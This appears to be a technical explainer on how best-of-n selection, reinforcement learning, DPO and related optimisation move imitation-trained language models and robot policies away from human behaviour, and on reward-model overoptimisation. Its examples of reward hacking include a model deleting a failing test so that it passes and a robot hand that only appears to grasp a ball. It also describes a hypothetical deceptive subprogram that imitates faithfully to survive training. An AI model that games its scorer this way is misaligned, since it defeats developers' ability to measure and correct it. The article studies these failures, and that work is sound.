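# Optimising a model that imitates people: how selection, reinforcement learning, search and amplification move it away from human behaviour

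## What a model that imitates people inherits, and what optimisation changes

In imitation learning, a system called an imitator learns to act by predicting what people do, using a record of situations and what people did in each. Large language models start out as imitators because they are first trained to predict the next word in text written mostly by people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of people would be unlikely to cause human extinction. But developers usually go on to optimise the model, which means favouring outputs that score well on some measure, and the outputs that score best may be ones that people would rarely produce.

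### How an imitator learns, and the safety claim

In the usual procedure, as Cohen and Hutter describe it, a neural network receives a context from the record, such as the first half of a sentence, and returns a probability for every possible next action, in this case every possible next word. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the action the person actually took more probable. Over many repetitions, the network's probabilities move towards the human distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the people would take each action, but they remain an estimate of it.

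If people in some context take a catastrophic action with probability p, an accurate imitator therefore takes it in that context with probability near p. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that gained total control over humanity and then accepted human extinction would be a conspicuously bad imitation, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would accept extinction. A system that maximises reward lacks this protection. It might accurately predict what people want and still do something else, because it chooses actions by their reward rather than by their resemblance to human behaviour.

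The claim is weak when p is very small. If the imitator's probability for any event may be off by 0.001, an action that people take once in a billion times is only guaranteed to have a rate below about one in a thousand in the imitator. The claim also limits only the rate per action, so the total can still be large. A programmer who writes ten programs a day needs nearly three years to write 10,000, while a widely used model may write that many in minutes. A habit that shows up in one program in 10,000 therefore hardly matters in one person but appears constantly in the model's output.

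### The people and the accuracy of the copy

Two assumptions carry the argument: the demonstrators (the people whose actions the model copies) are acceptable, and the imitator is accurate.

"Acceptable" can have a narrow meaning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, require only that the demonstrators can be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. A rude and sloppy programmer who would never wipe a customer's database is a good enough demonstrator for tasks where that is the danger. Carefully chosen demonstrators can also show how to avoid a disaster. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) starts from industrial robots that work beside people, where designers cannot list or simulate every way of injuring someone. Children and animals learn to avoid a disaster from a parent's response to the mere possibility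 of one, and the paper explores a similar approach for machines, beginning with a toy grid that has a cliff along one side. A player who knows about the cliff keeps well away from it, so the demonstrations record the detour even if nobody ever falls.

Text scraped off the web is different because nobody chose who wrote it. It contains fraud, malware and fictional villains, and a model that predicts it well will continue a malware tutorial when given the start of one. Here p is the rate at which people who write that sort of text do the harmful thing. Cohen and Hutter consider an extreme case, which they trace to the essayist Gwern Branwen, in which a model treats its context as a story about a superintelligent AI and might act the story out. They answer that a human author can narrate a takeover but cannot write a plan that would work, so a faithful continuation contains no working plan either.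 That seems right for world conquest, but the argument doesn't cover harms that ordinary authors know how to describe.

Many language models combine the two kinds of data. The starting models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, already trained to predict text, that were then fine-tuned with two passes through demonstrations people had written for the purpose. Even if the demonstrators are well chosen, conduct that is tolerable in a person of ordinary abilities may not be tolerable in something far more able. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that human-like drives combined with superhuman capability could be dangerous.

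Accuracy is harder to maintain over a long task than in a single prediction, because one mistake leads to a situation the demonstrators never met, where further mistakes are more likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite a standard result: if an imitator has an error rate of ε per action in the demonstrator's own situations, the bound on its error over a task of T steps grows as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. They propose an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking the demonstrator to act. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under this imitator is also bounded. In a toy simulation of a travel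 agent with three demanding clients, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The general form of the method needs far too much computation to run on a real language model.

When a system cannot imitate people exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates them, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out in *Against mimicry*. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator also has to assign some probability to actions that no demonstrator would take, because it cannot rule them out.

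Another worry is that the network might come to contain a goal-directed subprogram that predicts people faithfully to survive training, then pursues other ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the only useful thing such a subprogram could do during training is pass on the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant could do that equally well, so training should gradually remove the subprogram. They give no experimental evidence for this argument, and they make it only for imitators.

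### Why developers optimise anyway

A model that reproduces the human distribution also reproduces human skill, including human errors, but a model trained on human behaviour can sometimes exceed that skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in its data. It did this through low-temperature sampling, which concentrates the model's choices on its most probable moves. Players blunder in different ways, so the move that most of them favour can be better than the move any one of them would typically make. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from skill selection (drawing on the right expert for each question) and skill generalisation (combining what different experts know). Low-temperature sampling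 already departs from the human distribution, but in a fairly benign direction, because it makes rare actions even rarer within any one choice.

The larger gains have come from optimisation. DeepMind rated AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, both before and after reinforcement learning. The version trained only to imitate people, by supervised learning, ranked in the top 16 per cent of human players, and the final version ranked in the top 0.15 per cent, according to The Register (2019). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar jump in mathematics. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) recounts that the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on human demonstrations. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's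 score on AIME 2024, an American competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent with majority voting. The resulting model also mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read, a small sign of how far it had moved from human text.

Developers can optimise an imitator in four ways:

- Selection draws many outputs from the model and keeps one that scores well.
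- Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.
- Search looks ahead through possible sequences of actions and their consequences, with the imitator suggesting which ones to consider.
- Amplification gives a person the help of model copies and then trains a model to imitate what the person does with that help.

### Score, purpose and distance

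The proxy reward is the score that a developer optimises. It may come from a set of software tests, or from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It only approximates the true utility, which is what the developer wants. Overoptimisation begins when the proxy reward keeps rising but true utility falls.

To say how far optimisation has moved a model, one compares it with the base model, the model as it stood before. The density ratio of an output is its probability after optimisation divided by its probability under the base model. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the natural logarithm of that ratio, taken over the outputs of the optimised model, and its unit is the nat. Take a coding assistant with only three possible outputs:

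| Output | Base model | After optimisation | Density ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fix that fails | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| A fix that works | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| A trick that fools the scorer | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.23 |

Each contribution is the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio, and the three add up to a KL divergence of 0.46 nats. If the base model had given the trick a probability of one in a million, the same 10% would have contributed 1.15 nats. If the base probability had been zero, the divergence would be infinite. This is why Cohen and colleagues call the measure "safety-conscious". Keeping it low enough keeps very unlikely disasters very unlikely, whereas some other measures of distance barely change when a probability rises from almost zero to slightly more. The density ratio gives a simpler guarantee. If no output has a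 ratio above 10, no event can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the base model.

### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds, two of which matter most for models that imitate people.

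Regressional Goodhart happens when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the proxy equals true utility plus random error, the outputs with the highest scores tend to be good and also to have lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect for normally distributed utility and error. The expected gain in utility is the gain in score times the variance of the utility, divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. The developer gains less than the score suggests, but the answer with the higher score is still the better choice, because this kind of noise cannot make expected utility fall as the score rises.

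A fall in utility requires a different mechanism, such as extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and utility no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design range. Gao and colleagues give an example closer to language models. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will go on rewarding length past the point where it helps.

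Most proxies get their evidence from the human distribution. People write tests with ordinary programmers' mistakes in mind, and reward models learn from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers. Typical outputs therefore tend to stay where the proxy is reliable, and hard optimisation moves them out of that region. The taxonomy sorts cases but does not predict when a proxy will break. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that the taxonomy does not fully formalise the problem, and points to later work in which the outcome depends on how often very large values of the goal and of the error occur.

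### The deleted test

Suppose a user asks a model that imitates programmers to make a program's failing test pass, and one in 10,000 of its human-like answers does so by deleting the test. A user who takes a single answer will almost never see this. Now suppose a developer draws n independent answers and keeps one with the highest score, using a scorer that counts only passed tests and treats a missing test as a pass. The chance that at least one answer deletes the test is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 9.5% for 1,000 answers and 63% for 10,000.

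Whether the scorer then picks the deletion depends on how often honest answers pass. If the problem is too hard for any honest answer to pass, the scorer picks the deletion whenever it appears. If one answer in 1,000 passes honestly, and the scorer breaks ties at random, a developer who draws 1,000 answers ends up with a deletion about 6% of the time. If half of all answers pass honestly, the figure is 0.02%, only twice the original rate. The danger is greatest on tasks beyond the imitator's skill, which are the ones that gave the developer a reason to optimise.

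In the hardest case, the density ratio for deleting the test is about 950. The KL divergence is only 0.56 nats, hardly more than in the table above, because it averages over all outputs, which dilutes a large change in a rare one. (The general formula for the best of 1,000 samples, which assumes that no two scores tie, gives about 5.9 nats.) The proxy reward rises because the test now "passes" nearly one time in ten, up from almost never. True utility falls because the program is as broken as before and no longer has the test that revealed the fault. A developer who thinks of this trick can make the scorer check that the test still exists, but the same arithmetic then applies to any other trick that programmers occasionally use and the scorer does not catch.

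## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against a learned reward

A reward model learned from people's choices has flaws that nobody has listed, unlike the scorer in the deleted-test example, which had one flaw that a developer could find and fix. To find out how much optimisation is too much, researchers have to optimise against the reward model and check the results by a better standard. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurement of this kind in 2022, with models of the GPT-3 generation. Researchers still fit the formulas from that study to new data, though newer experiments have qualified some of its findings.

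### A reward model in place of people

Human judgement would be the natural standard, but it is expensive. People's preferences between two decent answers are often close, so each estimate takes many labels, and a curve takes many estimates. Gao and colleagues therefore let a "gold" reward model stand in for people. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, the project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions with the help of human feedback. The experiment had four steps:

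1. A GPT-3-style language model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored the answers, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they kept a tenth for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels.
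4. They optimised the language model against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score thus served as the true utility, and the researchers could easily measure it at every stage. They set its average for the starting model to zero and scaled it so that one unit was one standard deviation.

One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When answers were ranked by a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and the trends appear only in averages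 over many questions.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

Best-of-n changes no parameters, so under ideal conditions its KL divergence from the base model depends only on n. Each possible answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a random answer from the base model scores no higher. An answer with u = 0.99 is at the edge of the top 1%. If no two answers tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability, the rank of a random answer from the base model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

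The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n answers do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its density at u is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The base model's density is 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio, and it never exceeds n. Averaging its logarithm over the selected answers gives the KL divergence:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n when u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, it gives 11.0 − 1.0, or about 10 nats, so taking sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats.

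The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, as in the derivation. A language model has a finite set of possible answers of any given length, and many papers used the formula for it as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound in this case. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can at most make the better answer certain, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit.

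They also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer, so the formula is accurate as long as n²δ is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't. If each word of a 100-word answer had probability one half, the whole answer would have probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Ties between scores also lower the true figure, as in the deleted-test example.

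Most of the improvement comes at small n. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n samples beats a single fresh answer, on the score used for selection, with probability at most n/(n + 1). This limit is 99% at n = 100, where the formula gives 3.6 nats. Increasing n to 10,000 adds another 4.6 nats but can raise the win rate by less than one percentage point.

The model can lose its ordinary behaviour even when the KL divergence in this direction is small. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the other direction, which is averaged over the base model's outputs. The bound is n − 1 − log n, or about 992 nats for n = 1,000. The best of 1,000 samples is almost never a middling answer, but losing middling answers adds very little to the usual measure.

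### Two curves, each with a peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. It rose at first and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the averages well:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α sets the early gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both coefficients take different values for the two methods.

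A later theoretical result explains why the square root is a natural scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that if gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a model that moves K nats from its base cannot gain more than σ√(2K) on average. Gaining two standard deviations therefore takes at least 2 nats, and four takes at least 8. This limit applies even with a perfect proxy, and a flawed one falls short of it.

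The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the KL divergence is α²/4β² and the gain is α²/4β. (α/2β is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although one caption in the original paper gives it as the maximum score.) The following example uses invented coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
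| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

A developer who stopped at ten samples would already have 83% of the best possible gain, which is more than they would have after 60,000 samples. If a better proxy halved β to 0.1, the peak gain would double to 1.6 and the peak would move out to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples to reach. With a good enough proxy, the compute needed for sampling limits best-of-n long before overoptimisation does.

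The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and the gain there is β times d. With invented coefficients α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 20 nats with a gain of 0.90. The curve falls more gently after its peak than the best-of-n curve does. When d is twice its value at the peak, the best-of-n gain is back to zero, whatever the coefficients, while the reinforcement-learning gain is still 61% of its maximum.

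The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They did not test the reinforcement-learning formula in this way. That formula also cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

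They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept climbing roughly in proportion to d. Outside such an experiment, the developer sees only the proxy score and cannot tell from its steady climb that the peak has passed.

The two coefficients correspond loosely to the two kinds of Goodhart effect in the previous section. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Leo Gao partly agreed, and thought that only some of the regressional effect could be cleanly separated.

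### Better proxies delay the decline

Larger proxies did better under both methods. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the proxy grew. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons left a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing would give 0.693. Four passes lowered it to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

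Aouad and colleagues looked for that rule with current models, in the closest replication so far. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and ran best-of-n up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats. The highest gold score they reached grew roughly as the square root of log M.

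Their theory explains why the gain grows so slowly with more data. The gain is at most the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so beyond a certain point the data contain no more information to select on, and extra divergence adds nothing to the gain. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies roughly twice the budget.

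For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula and plain log M fit the peaks about equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. The evidence for the square root was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added realistic noise that flipped about a third of the labels. An idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweights a fixed pool of answers, gave the same result. The researchers did not train a language model against the proxies or use human labels.

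Other recent tests found problems much earlier. *APLOT* (2025) proposes a new way to train reward models and compares it with existing methods, using answers from Qwen2.5 models and a gold model of 27 billion parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, several of the existing reward models levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats (the best of about 19 samples). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ran best-of-n up to 405 samples, or 5 nats, and the standard reward model had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores of the three models compared. Each paper was promoting its own method, so the baselines may have been tuned less carefully. Even so, a limit in nats measured for one proxy doesn't carry over to another.

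Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that testing how well proxies predict preferences on a fixed set of examples is an unreliable way to choose between them. Their proxies were language models that judged short stories, and some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that simply answered did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, a writing model trained on the reasoning judges' verdicts reached a lower peak gold rating than one trained on the other judges' verdicts.

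The same thing happened within a single training run. Training against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Accuracy on human text measures how well the proxy judges the kind of text the imitator writes before optimisation, and optimisation then changes what the model writes.

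### Reinforcement learning spends more divergence

Best-of-n always draws its answers from the base model, and its KL divergence from that model grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning builds each change on the last, and in the runs by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a larger divergence.

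This doesn't make it the more dangerous method at a given score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

They concluded that KL divergence tracks optimisation well within one method but should not be used to compare methods. Some changes add divergence without affecting either score. For example, switching from American to British spelling would greatly increase a model's KL divergence without improving its writing. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

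Theory suggests that the extra KL divergence comes from the training process, because maximising reward under a KL limit does not require it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) compares best-of-n with the ideal solution to that problem. If the reward is a sum of contributions from neighbouring words, and n grows at the right rate with the length of the answer, the divergence per word between the two approaches zero. For a single draw, they coincide exactly only when the rewards follow one particular exponential distribution. Real reward models score answers as a whole, so the result only suggests that best-of-n comes close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence.

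A KL penalty is the natural way to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point, but its effect surprised Gao and colleagues. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It affected the gold score only by halting the model earlier on the same curve, as early stopping would have done. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they set it to zero in all their other experiments. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already discourages large changes from one update to the next. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

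The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. In the online discussion, leogao was less confident in it than in the paper's other results, because the same behaviour had recurred in some other environments but not always under other settings. He guessed that penalised runs differ because they take many more steps to travel the same distance.

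Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons from the optimised model and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to k such rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is β·d·log k more than a single round would give. The extra term offsets some of the extremal losses but not the regressional ones. Taken literally, the formula implies k times the best gain of one round, which is unrealistic for large k, and Gao and colleagues say that it must break down at some point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but gains less with each round.

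### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some newer methods do not use a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The training objective measures changes in both probabilities against the base model, and a coefficient controls how closely the trained model must stay to that base. Since there is no separate score to exploit, one might hope that overoptimisation would disappear.

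Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of the KL coefficient. In place of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the base model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO, whose objective aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected summaries, was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC.

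The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall on the square-root scale but do not show which of these two curves is right.

Some of the exploitation was easy to see. Summaries tended to get longer because the preference data favoured length, and the smallest model exploited this the most. But when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length in the training objective, the decline remained and may even have got worse. The models could still exploit other weaknesses in the data.

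### The size of the model being optimised

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger language model exploits a proxy's weaknesses sooner. They compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a better gold score and had less to gain, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They suggested that a larger model might simply imitate the human demonstrations more accurately, without being more likely to exploit the proxy's errors. They tested only two sizes, and later work suggests that the relationship is less simple.

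In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, larger models did do better. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost at once, and the largest resisted overoptimisation best. The two findings are compatible because in DPO the language model also serves as the reward model. A larger model is therefore also a larger proxy, and in the 2022 work, larger proxies also took longer to be overoptimised.

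Raychev and colleagues used separate models for writing and judging, and found the opposite effect of size, at least with judges that reasoned. They trained Qwen3 models with a version of DPO in which the model keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest writing models were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter writing model peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. With judges that answered without reasoning, larger writing models did better throughout. The experiment qualifies the earlier finding but does not refute it, because these peaks are measured in training steps and the 2022 peaks were measured in nats.

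The practical lesson from this experiment was to use a larger judge. When the judges answered directly, moving from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter judge improved a 4-billion-parameter writer about as much as doubling the writer's size. With a decent judge, keeping the writer very close to the base model limited its improvement. When the researchers let it move further away, its peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into ratings. The KL divergence from the base model rose from roughly 0.06 to 0.9 nats, although these figures come from smoothed records and are not precise.

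### What a gold model leaves out

These curves show how far a proxy can be trusted as a guide to the gold model's scores, which are not the same as what people want. In the riddle, the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge. It had learned from a limited set of human labels and belonged to the same family of models as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. Any mistakes they share count as successes in the experiment, so people may start to find the answers worse before the gold score peaks.

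Human labels have a similar problem, since people can only prefer what looks right to them. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Their experiment left out this source of error, which they suspect accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do. It also left out deliberate manipulation, because their models were too weak to try it, and they warn that the curves might not hold for models that could.

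Raychev and colleagues found more direct evidence of a gold model's limits. Their gold model had learned from Reddit users' votes on stories, and it agreed with those votes on 79% of new pairs of human stories. But when a different judge compared stories from writers trained with the two kinds of proxy, the side that the gold model favoured won only 42 of 80 comparisons, little better than chance.

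In one of the runs with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. People given a wide range of prompts would almost never do that. The gold model compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise a story for opening like nearly all the others.

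## Best-of-n on robot policies, and softer ways to select

A gold reward model may share its proxy's mistakes. Robot experiments can use a more direct standard: whether the robot finishes its task and whether it hits anything on the way. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n to a simulated robot controlled by a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns actions. Drawing more candidates helped on average, even with a flawed scorer, but on some tasks it made the robot less successful or less safe.

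### What the robot imitates

The policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions) was a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 fine-tuned for a safety benchmark. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fine-tuning data as 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. For each task, a person marked a few key gripper positions, which took about 1.8 minutes, and a motion planner worked out collision-free paths through them in many different layouts. People then screened the results. The fine-tuned policy therefore imitates a planner that people guided and checked, rather than people steering the robot by hand.

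The trained policy was less safe than the demonstrations. Cui and colleagues tested it on reaching past human hands that held unfamiliar objects, a level of difficulty they had left out of the training data. The policy collided in 10.0% of trials, while the planner never collided. When trained on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, the policy collided in 12.7% of trials.

### Choosing among 75 actions

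The policy generates n short sequences of actions, and a verifier scores them. The robot follows the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, and then the process repeats. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so it can include up to 40 of these selections.

The verifier was a physics simulator that ran each candidate forward for five steps. It gave a safety score between −1 and 0, lower for more predicted violations, and a progress score between −1 and 1. The proxy reward was the average of the two. Khattar and colleagues compared an accurate simulator with three flawed ones. One added random errors to predicted object positions, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The flaws affected only the scores, and the episodes ran in the accurate simulator.

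The 60 tasks included grasping objects safely, handing things to a person, and avoiding obstacles and human hands. The researchers ran ten episodes per task at each value of n (1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75).

| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, under-responsive arm | 48.7% | 7.8% |
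| Best of 75, over-responsive arm | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Best of 75, position errors | 44.5% | 9.8% |

Selection with an accurate verifier made the robot safer than the imitator it started from, and nearly all the gain in safe completion was achieved by n = 5. Even selection with the flawed verifiers was slightly better than no selection on both measures.

The declines appear in smaller groups of tasks, which Khattar and colleagues picked out after seeing the results. On the hardest tasks involving people, safe completion with an over-responsive simulated arm fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. This drop remained when they increased the number of episodes per task from 10 to 18, but a similar drop on the easiest obstacle tasks weakened. The largest declines are in single tasks with ten episodes each. In one, the robot placed a banana successfully every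 time, but episodes with a violation rose from four at n = 5 to eight at n = 50.

### Why more candidates favour inflated scores

As in regressional Goodhart, the winning candidate's score tends to be too high, by an amount that grows with the number of candidates. If all candidates were equally good and the errors in their scores followed a normal distribution, the winner's error would average 1.2 standard deviations with 5 candidates and 2.4 with 75. This is the winner's curse, known from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

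In the robot study, a candidate could earn the maximum score for approaching an object by bringing the gripper 8 cm closer. Position errors of 10 cm could easily hide that difference. With these errors, the actions selected at n = 75 had an average proxy reward of 0.190, but the same actions averaged only 0.020 in the accurate simulator.

Inflated scores do harm when the overrated candidates are bad, such as a movement that hits a hand although the verifier predicts a clear path. To count such cases, Khattar and colleagues discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. Any unsafe action chosen this way had been predicted to be safe, so no filter that relies on the verifier's own predictions can catch it. With position errors, the rule chose an unsafe action 95 times at n = 5 and 161 times at n = 75, in the same saved situations.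 Part of the increase may come from 268 situations in which the rule made no choice at n = 5 because all five candidates had predicted violations. The count also rose with the other two flaws, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always takes the top candidate, however small its lead. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proposed a gentler rule:

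1. Draw n candidates from the base model.
2. Score each one with the proxy reward.
3. Give each candidate the weight exp(β × score).
4. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The number β sets the strength of selection and is unrelated to the β in the overoptimisation curves. At β = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, which is the same as taking a single sample from the base model. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

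Suppose a robot has four candidate actions, and the verifier overrates action A.

| Action | Score | True value | Chance at β = 1 | Chance at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 53% | 88% |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 32% | 12% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.2% |
| D | −1.0 | −1.0 | 3% | almost 0 |

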